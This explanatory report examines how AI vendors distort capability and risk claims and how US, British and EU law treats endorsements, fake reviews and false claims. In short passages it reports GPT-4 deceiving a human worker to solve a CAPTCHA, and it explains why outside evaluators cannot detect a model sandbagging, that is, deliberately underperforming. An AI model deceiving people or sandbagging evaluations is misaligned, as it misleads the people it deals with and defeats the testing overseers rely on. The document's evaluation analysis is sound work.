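Reports of a company suppressing research on its own products are rarer than general suspicion suggests, and the best-known one concerns jobs. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (December 2025), WIRED cited four people close to the situation who claimed that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish work on AI's negative effects. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after coming to that view. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing any papers that went unpublished. The claim is more believable in light of what insiders told Reuel and colleagues about unflattering results.

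Leaving things out can also make a model sound more frightening. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, testers described how it had got an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped the model. Famous writers have since repeated the story as a sign of what AI can do unaided. Quanta's author argues that such stories are the best kind of advertising. OpenAI may have been summarising, but omitting the human help makes the model look more cunning than it was.

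### What outside testers cannot see

Independent tests would be the natural way to settle these disputes, and they partly did so for Mythos Preview. Outsiders could use the published proofs to check Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography, but they can test how a model behaves only with the access its vendor allows.

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that it had "limited access to information about the model" and that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging". A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately underperforms, for example by failing a dangerous task it could complete. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, quotes both remarks and concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Outside testers usually see only a model's answers to their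 questions, which don't show whether it is unable or unwilling to do something. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants the European Union to give its evaluators deeper access, but METR's warning does not depend on the institute's opinion.

Outside testers are also limited by time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic ran a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before using it more widely inside the company, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were monitoring its use. If the developer's own review missed it, an outside team with a few days and less access would probably have missed it too. A clean result from a short outside test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a bad result, like AISI's with Mythos 5, is strong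 evidence of a problem.

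## How much does this change what the public and policymakers believe?

The evidence that commercial distortion occurs is stronger than the evidence that it reaches people, and the evidence that it changes what they believe or do is the weakest. Meta entered a customised model on Arena, and a contractor for Build American AI ran false accounts. Occurrence, reach and effect have to be assessed separately, because a company can publish a flattering score that nobody reads, and a paid video can reach a million people without changing anyone's mind.

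A rough formula connects reach to belief:

average change in belief = r × d × k

The average change in an audience's belief is r × d × k, where r is the share of the audience that the message reaches, d is the average change among those people, and k is the share of that change that lasts. Suppose a sponsored video reaches 3% of adults and raises their estimate of a chatbot's accuracy by 5 points, half of which fades within a month. The average adult's estimate has then risen by less than a tenth of a point. If a vendor's briefing has the same effect on 30 of the 40 people who advise a committee, the average estimate among the 40 rises by almost 2 points. Figures on influencer spending can at most help to estimate r.

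### Buyers use scores to decide what to try

Professionals who work with AI models seem fairly wary of benchmark scores. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 (eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy). All of them used scores to compare models, but few took a score as proof that a model was good enough for a particular job. A low score could stop a model from being used, but a high score did not guarantee that it would be. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" to a project, while a software developer said they had never seen anyone decide on a launch because of a benchmark.

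If buyers behave like this, an inflated score gets a model onto the shortlist without guaranteeing a sale. Suppose a law firm has time to try three of ten models and picks the three with the best public scores. One made the top three only because its vendor published the best of many runs. The firm's own trial will probably show that this model is mediocre, and the firm will buy another. But the model that ranked fourth may have been the best of the ten for legal work, and even a careful trial could not show this because it didn't include that model.

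Researchers were more trusting of benchmark scores. An AI team lead told Hardy and colleagues that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Distorted scores may therefore have a more direct effect on which research ideas survive than on which products companies buy.

The interviews have limits. The researchers recruited the 19 interviewees through their own contacts, referrals and social media, and most of them built or tested models for a living. Someone choosing a subscription at home has no internal benchmark to use. People are also unreliable at reporting what influenced them, so a manager may sincerely deny that a leaderboard affected a decision when it did. In the artificial market that Erlei and colleagues built, where participants could not run their own tests, a published accuracy score changed their choices.

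### A simulated market with secret tests

Hardy and colleagues' interviews also informed the simulation by Dave and colleagues, in which scores and user satisfaction diverged even though no vendor set out to cheat. The simulation covers six vendors, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 simulated months. Each vendor has a level of skill in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent, and each benchmark weights those six skills differently. A vendor's published score never falls, which imitates the habit of reporting the best result.

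The researchers used the simulation to test what happens when evaluators keep all their test questions secret. They measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best. With AI systems playing the vendors, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

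The gap can widen because a secret test may reward a slightly different mix of skills from the public one. Suppose a clinical benchmark gives 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a vendor's model rates 50 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its score is

0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5

If the secret version weights the two skills equally, the same model scores 65. The score has gone up, but doctors who need a knowledgeable model are no better off. On a benchmark that mostly tests the vendor's strongest skill, the same change would lower the score and usually bring it closer to what customers experience.

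When the researchers gave the secret tests the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. On the three benchmarks where the gap widened, it did so in all ten AI-driven runs. When the researchers replaced the AI systems with simple rules, 12 of the 13 results moved in the same direction as in the AI-driven runs. But the findings also depend on choices the researchers made by hand, including the weights. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based runs. Four of the 13 results reversed when the researchers measured them against customers who care mostly about safety.

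Dave and colleagues offer the simulation only as a source of hypotheses. One practical hypothesis is that an evaluator who builds a holdout set should check that it tests the same mix of skills as the public questions. The simulation cannot show how much scores influence buyers, because the researchers had to decide in advance how much each group of customers trusts leaderboards.

### What would isolate the effect on the public

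Branford and Kraft argue that prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI systems are becoming more human-like. That is plausible, but their argument is conceptual, and a belief that AI is improving quickly may be correct. View counts don't show whether beliefs changed either, since the host of a sponsored video may doubt the sponsor's main message, as *SciShow*'s does. Akesson and colleagues measured changes in shoppers' choices in an imitation shop, but they tested fake product reviews, and most shoppers know how to interpret reviews. Claims about AI reasoning are harder to interpret, so they could have a larger effect or almost none.

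Isolating the effect of commercial distortion would take an experiment that compares distorted evidence with complete evidence. Take Halden, the imaginary vendor whose contract-checking model scored 82% on the one test it advertised and 72.4% over all five. Researchers could divide people at random into three groups:

- The first group learns nothing about Halden's results.
- The second sees all five tests.
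- The third sees only the advertised one.

Everyone then estimates how many of 100 new contracts the model would get right, and chooses between Halden and its rival. Suppose the average estimate is 65 in the group that heard nothing from Halden, 72 in the group given an honest account, and 80 in the group given Halden's advertisement. The advertisement raised estimates by 15 points compared with silence, but an honest account would have raised them by 7, so the distortion is 8 points. An experiment without the honest-account group would count all 15 points as harm.

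Such an experiment needs a lot of people. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number required in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the spread of people's answers and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. If answers vary by about 20 points and researchers want to detect a 2-point effect, each group needs about 1,570 people. A second round of questions a month later would show how much of the effect lasts. The researchers could add a fourth group that sees the advertised test and learns that Halden paid for it. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect on people who had been made to read the claim, so it would have to be combined with data on how many people ever see one.

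### One policy claim, traced to its origin

A research scientist in policy told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks meant to inform policy have to measure what a system can do in absolute terms, not only whether it beats another. Vendors hold much of that evidence, and an American government advisory about China shows how it can spread beyond them.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI did it in bulk, through proxies that got round American companies' restrictions, and that this was the core of how they developed AI.

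Companies that compete with the accused made parts of this claim first. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks said in January 2025 that OpenAI had evidence against DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give Fortune any details. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo on the subject to the House select committee on China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February and described "industrial-scale campaigns" by three of the six companies, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

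In April, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee about a memo OpenAI had sent it. He attributed the accusation to OpenAI, then stated as fact that Chinese companies use such attacks to build near-frontier models "without costly innovation". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that later that month a White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". An official who had read the testimony, the memo and the press coverage might have counted three sources. If each were independent and quadrupled the odds that the accusation was true, together they would multiply the odds by 64. If all three repeated one disclosure, they should only quadruple the odds. The right figure is somewhere in between, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported what they had seen on their own systems.

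Nobody outside the agencies can say what share of the evidence came from the vendors. The only footnote in the advisory's account of DeepSeek cites DeepSeek's own technical report, for a training cost of $5.6 million that the agencies call misleading. But the vendors hold the logs of who queried their models, and Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the advisory also describes a method of extracting a model's hidden reasoning by having the model reconstruct how it reached its previous answer. Anthropic had described the same method in nearly the same terms. Other details, such as how Chinese companies detect countermeasures, would be hard to see from a vendor's logs, so the agencies probably had their own sources too.

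Some of the accusation can be checked without trusting a vendor. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found further evidence in dozens of Chinese papers.

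| What the agencies claim | What American vendors reported | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers train on American models' answers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported attempts | Chinese researchers describe doing it |
| Companies evade restrictions with proxies and false accounts | Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts | The agencies' own account |
| Distillation is the core of these companies' development | Anthropic wrote that their advances depend on it "in significant part" | Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several |
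| The Chinese government was probably aware | Anthropic reported no evidence that Beijing was directing it | Government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to copy American models |

The third claim matters most for policy, and it has the weakest support. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and they go further than Anthropic did. But scale is weak evidence. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, which would mean DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens from Claude. Lambert's team had used 20 billion in one stage of training a much more modest model of its own. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other vendors,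 or through accounts that Anthropic missed. Lambert also warns that quantity is a crude measure, since adding a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the model trained on them worse.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released updated versions under the same names, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the list cannot be right as written. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download.

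None of this means that the vendors made the story up. Anthropic had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, which is mildly embarrassing. But the accusation also makes the company look good, because it implies that its models are worth copying, and it supports the limits on chip exports that Anthropic already favoured. Its post argues that people wrongly take China's progress as a sign that those limits have failed. By November a US official was telling Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. On 16 November the government announced tighter limits on chips. The distillation claim may have contributed to that decision, but Washington had been tightening those limits for years before Anthropic's post.

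The agencies also advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer whom a vendor wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. Outside testers are at particular risk because a benchmark run can closely resemble the pattern Anthropic describes, with thousands of repetitive prompts aimed at one skill. The agencies suggest telling legitimate researchers about the alterations, but the vendor would decide who counts as legitimate.

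## What do the laws on endorsements, fake reviews and false claims require?

In the United States, vendors' claims about AI capabilities fall under the general ban on deceptive business practices in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. No federal law was written specifically for such claims. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, so a vendor can break the law with a figure that is literally true.

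### Paid praise

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. An endorser must disclose a material connection to the advertiser if a "significant minority" of the audience does not know about or expect it. A free product or the chance of a prize can count as a material connection, even if the seller asks for nothing in return. A creator who praised ChatGPT after a free stay at OpenAI's New York retreat would probably have to mention the trip.

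What the audience expects depends on the setting. Viewers assume that a film star in a television commercial is paid, so the star need not disclose the fee. But a tennis player who is paid to praise an eye clinic on a talk show must disclose the payment, because viewers would not expect it there.

The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which means hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand. On social media it should be unavoidable. A note on the influencer's profile page or one that appears only after a click on "more" fails this standard. A platform's built-in label can also fail, for instance if it appears in small white letters on a pale background for five seconds.

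The advertiser, the endorser and any agency between them are all responsible. Advertisers should instruct the people they pay, monitor their posts and act when someone leaves out a disclosure. But the Guides are only the FTC's interpretation of the law, so to punish an unlabelled post, the FTC has to show that the post broke section 5 itself.

Disclosing a payment does not always prevent deception. If a manufacturer offers customers $20 for each positive review, the reviews are deceptive even if they disclose the payment, because customers are paid only if they write something positive. Under the Guides, the same reasoning applies to a website that sells higher places in its product rankings.

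### Fake reviews

In 2024 the FTC turned part of this guidance into a binding rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*. It bans buying or selling fake reviews, paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, reviews by insiders who hide their connection, and company-controlled review sites that pose as independent. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the rule also bans suppressing negative reviews and misusing fake indicators of social media influence, such as bought followers.

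The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. FTC staff explain that courts can impose civil penalties on companies that knowingly break it. The maximum is $53,088 per violation. In the Amazon study, each fake review for the cheaply made $25 product cost its seller about $19, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the full penalty would add about $53 to the expected cost of each review.

A start-up that buys GitHub stars to impress investors might also break the rule, but only if a court accepted that GitHub is a social media platform and that stars measure influence there.

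### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, a duty the FTC calls *substantiation*. A company that makes a claim without that basis breaks the law even if the claim later proves true. Under a 1984 policy statement, the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of testing and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that refers to proof, with words such as "tests show", must have that proof.

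Workado advertised its tool for telling human writing from AI writing as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would average 50%. Workado said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the complaint the model had been trained or fine-tuned only to classify academic writing. The 98% figure may have been roughly right for students' essays.

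The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it at the time (Federal Register, 2025), so it did not have to prove that the number was wrong. The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors without "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The announcement included no fine.

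It is still unclear what evidence the FTC would accept for claims about a typical AI model. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that companies will need information about how a model was trained as well as how it was tested. A vendor that relied on a benchmark score could then have to show that the test questions were not in the training data.

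The FTC's case against accessiBe involved both an unsupported capability claim and paid praise. The company sold a plug-in that it claimed could make any website comply with the international guidelines on access for people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that the plug-in failed on basic elements such as menus, headings and images, and that accessiBe had paid for articles that looked like independent reviews. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Misleading Artificial Intelligence Claims by Marketer of Website Accessibility Widget* (2025), the company paid $1,900 for one blog post and approved the text before publication. Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million for Falsely Touting Capabilities* reports a further allegation that accessiBe asked some reviewers to leave out or remove the word "sponsored". The FTC's final order of April 2025 required the company to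 pay $1 million and barred it from presenting paid reviewers as impartial.

### The American record in 2026

Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI products "AI washing". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen such FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses, so the FTC protects business customers as well as consumers.

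The most brazen of them involved Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" would pick up relevant conversations through smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, no such tool existed, and the companies were reselling email lists that they had bought from data brokers and marked up heavily. The FTC (2026) finalised the orders on 27 August.

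The table lists the Cox case with other actions of 2026 on AI claims or reviews.

| Case | What the government alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Air AI, March | Misled entrepreneurs about earnings, refunds and what its services could do | An $18 million judgment, of which the operators must pay $50,000, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
| TruHeight, by May | Broke the reviews rule while selling supplements meant to make children taller | Settlement |
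| Premium Home Service, May | Wrote and bought five-star reviews for a repair business with no technicians | A lawsuit seeking civil penalties |
| Cox Media Group and two others, May to August | Sold a listening tool that did not exist | $930,000 |
| Shein, December | Suppressed negative reviews and misrepresented shipping times | A proposed $100 million settlement |

The two cases in the table that used the reviews rule followed ten warning letters the FTC sent in December 2025 (Inside Privacy, *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, 2026). Some customers could get refunds from the Shein settlement, which *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) reported on 3 December.

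The AI cases brought in far less money. Air AI's operators will pay less than 0.3% of the judgment because, according to the FTC, they cannot afford the rest. The law also makes large sums harder to obtain. DLA Piper explains that when a company has broken section 5 but no specific rule, the FTC must win an order against it before suing in federal court to get money for customers. A first-time exaggeration about an AI model therefore carries less financial risk than a batch of fake reviews.

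None of these cases involved a leading model developer or a leaderboard ranking. Fraud against small businesses is easier to prove, and the victims can show what they lost.

On 22 December 2025 the FTC also set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could generate reviews for subscribers. The order came from a 2024 settlement and had banned the company from offering any such service. The FTC voted two to none, reasoning that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation, since a tool is not unlawful merely because someone could misuse it, and that the order burdened AI innovation. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the FTC's first action under a White House instruction to review its past orders for such burdens, and notes that the FTC rarely reopens a settled case.

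The FTC changed its policy on tools when it released Rytr from its order, but false claims about those tools remain illegal. The FTC said at the time that it would still pursue companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do, and it brought the Cox case five months later. That case also shows that the FTC now distinguishes between suppliers of misleading marketing material, such as the two smaller firms that supplied Cox, and suppliers of general tools that some subscribers might abuse, such as Rytr.

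A policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 may matter more to the states. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency warned companies they may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's. Under this theory, a vendor could break federal law by obeying a state one. Laws that only require vendors to publish accurate information look much safer from this argument, since vendors can comply without changing a model's answers.

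### Claims made to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, can act against exaggerated claims about AI aimed at investors. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

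In January 2025 the SEC took action against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people still handled most of the orders. The SEC ordered the company to stop the violations but did not fine it. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed users' purchases. They alleged that contractors overseas did the work by hand.

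Securities law treats half-truths differently from silence, which matters when companies disclose results selectively. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. A vendor that publishes no safety results has probably not misled investors under that rule, but one that tells them its model "leads on coding benchmarks" after losing on most of those it ran is much more vulnerable to a suit.

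### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so the regulator need not show that anyone was misled. They include commissioning fake reviews, hiding that a reviewer received an incentive, and passing off paid promotion as editorial content. Sites that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes, which the American rule does not require of platforms such as Amazon. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court.

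The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar list, which since 2022 has banned fake reviews and claims that reviews come from real customers when the trader has taken no reasonable steps to check. Courts and regulators can order a trader to produce its evidence for a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if it fails to do so. This is close to the American duty of substantiation, but that duty and Britain's advertising code also require the trader to have the evidence before advertising.

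Both laws mainly protect consumers. A company that buys an AI system because of a misleading score must rely on separate and generally weaker rules about advertising between businesses. This is a large gap because many AI customers are companies.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is unusual in directly regulating what AI developers say about danger. It prohibits *frontier developers*, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

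The definition of *catastrophic risk* covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with biological, chemical or similar weapons, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The ban does not cover hallucination rates, coding scores or harm to individual teenagers.

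As worded, the ban covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so a company that invented a danger to advertise its model could break it. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect Anthropic over the error it found and corrected in its April 2026 risk report. It would not protect a company that publicly ruled out a danger its own tests had found.

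Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.01% of revenue. The British consumer law would allow a fine of up to $1 billion on the same company, though for different conduct.

New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The legislature's original version barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in their required safety documents. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

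The EU's AI Act relies more on reports to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including their testing methods and results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also tell businesses that build on a model about its capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must run evaluations, including attempts to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents.

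Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. Providers do not have to publish most of the information they submit, so the AI Office might see unflattering results while customers see only the advertisement. The AI Act does not require the advertisement to match those results.

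### Four examples

These rules cover some of the practices in earlier sections much better than others. The table gives the likely legal position for each practice, though no court has decided a case quite like the middle two.

| Example | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A paid post praising a chatbot, with no label | Illegal | Illegal, whether or not it misled anyone |
| An advertisement citing a best-of-N leaderboard score | Probably legal if the ranked model is the one on sale | The same, under a general test of whether the claim misleads |
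| An advertisement citing a benchmark that the vendor secretly funded | Probably illegal | Arguable, as a misleading omission |
| A paid post about AI policy, with no label | Mostly legal | Usually illegal in the EU, but outside British consumer law |

Suppose a vendor pays a fitness influencer $5,000 to recommend its chatbot and she does not disclose the payment. Her followers would give the recommendation less weight if they knew she was paid, and many would not guess it. The vendor, the influencer and the agency that hired her could all be liable. If she really uses the chatbot and meant what she said, the 2024 reviews rule would probably not apply, because her post is neither a fake testimonial nor a customer review. The FTC would then have to rely on section 5 of the FTC Act, and a first offence would seldom bring a fine unless the FTC had formally warned the company beforehand.

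**The best-of-N score.** Suppose the vendor tests 27 versions of a model on Arena, releases the highest scorer and advertises its rank. The rank is real and Arena allowed the tests. In the nearest example in the Guides, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study of its acne treatment but withholds a larger and better one that found no significant improvement. The dermatologist's claim that the treatment is "clinically proven" is deceptive, and the company is liable for it. Halden, which hid four worse tests of the same product it was selling, would be in much the same position.

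The analogy is weaker because the withheld Arena scores belong to versions that nobody can buy. The FTC would also have to show that the difference matters to customers, and a lucky gain of a few points barely changes how often a model wins. The FTC's case would be far stronger if the ranked version was not the one on offer, as with Llama 4. A competitor that lost business could also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act.

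Arena has its own duties under the Guides. A review site that takes money from the manufacturers it ranks should disclose this clearly, even if the money does not affect the ranking. Arena could answer that its customers pay for evaluations, much as a paper company pays an association to certify its product. The Guides do not require disclosure of a reasonable certification fee, because buyers expect companies to pay one. A survey could show whether visitors to Arena expect AI companies to be paying it.

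The Guides cover the **secretly funded benchmark** most directly. In one of their examples, a drug company pays much of the cost of a study that an outside organisation designs and runs. If the company's advertisement cites the findings, it should disclose the funding, because readers might trust the results less if they knew.

OpenAI's use of FrontierMath only partly fits this. OpenAI produced the December 2024 score itself, so its chart relied on the reputation of Epoch AI's test but did not present a finding by Epoch AI. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that there was no endorsement. The duty also applies to the advertising, and a research paper is not normally an advertisement, so Epoch AI's silence in a paper would not by itself have broken it.

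The Guides require a disclosure to make the nature of the connection clear but not to give its complete details, so a disclosure can comply and still omit a fact readers need. For example, "OpenAI funded this benchmark" would probably be enough, without telling readers that the company could read the questions.

American consumer law is weakest on paid posts about AI policy. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that no federal regulation requires influencers to disclose payment for political support. The FTC makes an exception for political messages, and the Federal Election Commission has considered rules several times without adopting any. Four states have their own rules, but only for state and local races.

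The Guides count an entire industry as a "product", so by their wording someone paid to praise the AI industry would be endorsing a product. But the Guides may not fill the gap, because the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than advertising, and the FTC has limited power over non-profits such as Build American AI. The sample lines that the group gave to influencers also offered nothing for sale.

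The people who arrange such posts know about the exception. One agency told a TikTok creator that "disclosure is not required" and that its posts would not name the group paying for them. That campaign was about the cost of living and was funded by a Democratic group, so the practice is not limited to AI or to one party. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (October 2026) reported a sting in which 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote election candidates without disclosing payment. Platform rules can also discourage prominent disclosure. TikTok bans paid political content, and one influencer told the Times that he and a campaign had put the disclosure in the comments to avoid having the post removed.

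A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June 2026 would require anyone who accepts payment from a candidate or political committee to disclose it clearly. As the Times describes it, the bill might not cover a non-profit that pays for videos that discuss AI legislation but mention no candidate. Takano acknowledges that campaigns can hide payments behind layers of contractors.

By contrast, since October 2025 the EU's regulation on political advertising has covered paid messages designed to influence legislation, as well as elections. These messages must carry a label and identify the sponsor, so the two Instagram videos that did not name Build American AI would not have complied if they had been aimed at a European law.

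A vendor can also mix commercial and political speech, for example by paying a creator to demonstrate its chatbot and urge viewers to oppose a state AI bill in the same video. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets as commercial speech even though they also discussed public health, because they were advertisements, referred to a product and served the company's financial interest. On that reasoning, the creator would have to disclose the payment. She probably would not have to if the video only urged viewers to oppose the bill.

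## Does disclosure work?

Most countries legally require paid endorsers to disclose that they were paid. Whether this helps depends on how many endorsers comply, what audiences do with the information, and how sellers respond to the requirement. Most of the evidence comes from influencer marketing, laboratory experiments and medicine, and very little comes from AI.

### Most paid posts carry no label

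Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, collected more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. Of these, 773,393 carried a disclosure such as "#ad". The researchers estimated that brands had paid for about 19 million of the undisclosed posts, or 96% of all sponsored posts.

Nobody can look up which unlabelled posts a brand paid for, so the researchers inferred it from the wording:

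1. They took the labelled posts as examples of advertising. Typical phrases were "use code" and "limited edition".
2. For examples of ordinary posts, they took unlabelled posts that contained one of the 20 commonest phrases in such posts, such as "last night", and none of the 20 commonest phrases in advertisements.
3. They deleted those phrases and trained a program to tell the two groups apart by the remaining words. On examples kept out of the training, it classified 89.2% of the advertisements and 91.8% of the ordinary posts correctly.
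4. They ran the program on the other 97 million unlabelled posts, and it classified 24% of them as advertisements.

Some of that 24% must be false alarms, since the program misclassified 8.2% of ordinary posts. If s is the true share of advertisements, then

0.24 = 0.892 × s + 0.082 × (1 − s)

which makes s just under 20%, or about 19 million posts.

The weak point is the 8.2% error rate, which the researchers measured on unusually chatty posts. The program probably makes more mistakes on posts like a fan's excited message about a sale. If the true error rate were 20%, the same equation would give about 5.6 million hidden advertisements, and the undisclosed share would fall to 88%. At 24%, the equation would give no hidden advertisements. The estimate could also be too low, because brands and influencers may leave the label off the posts that sound least like advertising, and the program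 would miss many of those.

Ershov and colleagues tested how far off their estimate could be. For their most cautious count, they trained the program using a random mix of unlabelled posts as the ordinary examples. Some of those posts were hidden ads, so the program learned to treat some sales language as ordinary and undercounted them. Even so, the undisclosed share of ads was 82%. When they used ChatGPT to sort the training examples instead, the share was 97%.

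All of these versions rely on wording, without checking contracts. Earlier research on affiliate links, which the paper cites, provides better corroboration. These links earn the poster a commission when a follower buys something, so the commercial tie is visible. Among posts with such links, 93% on YouTube and 95% on Pinterest had no disclosure.

Years of American guidance and warning letters made little difference. The average brand's undisclosed share of sponsored posts fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021. In late 2019 the FTC told influencers to put the disclosure label at the start of a post. Only 9 of the 268 brands showed a clear shift. Brands founded after 2000 and those with many followers disclosed least.

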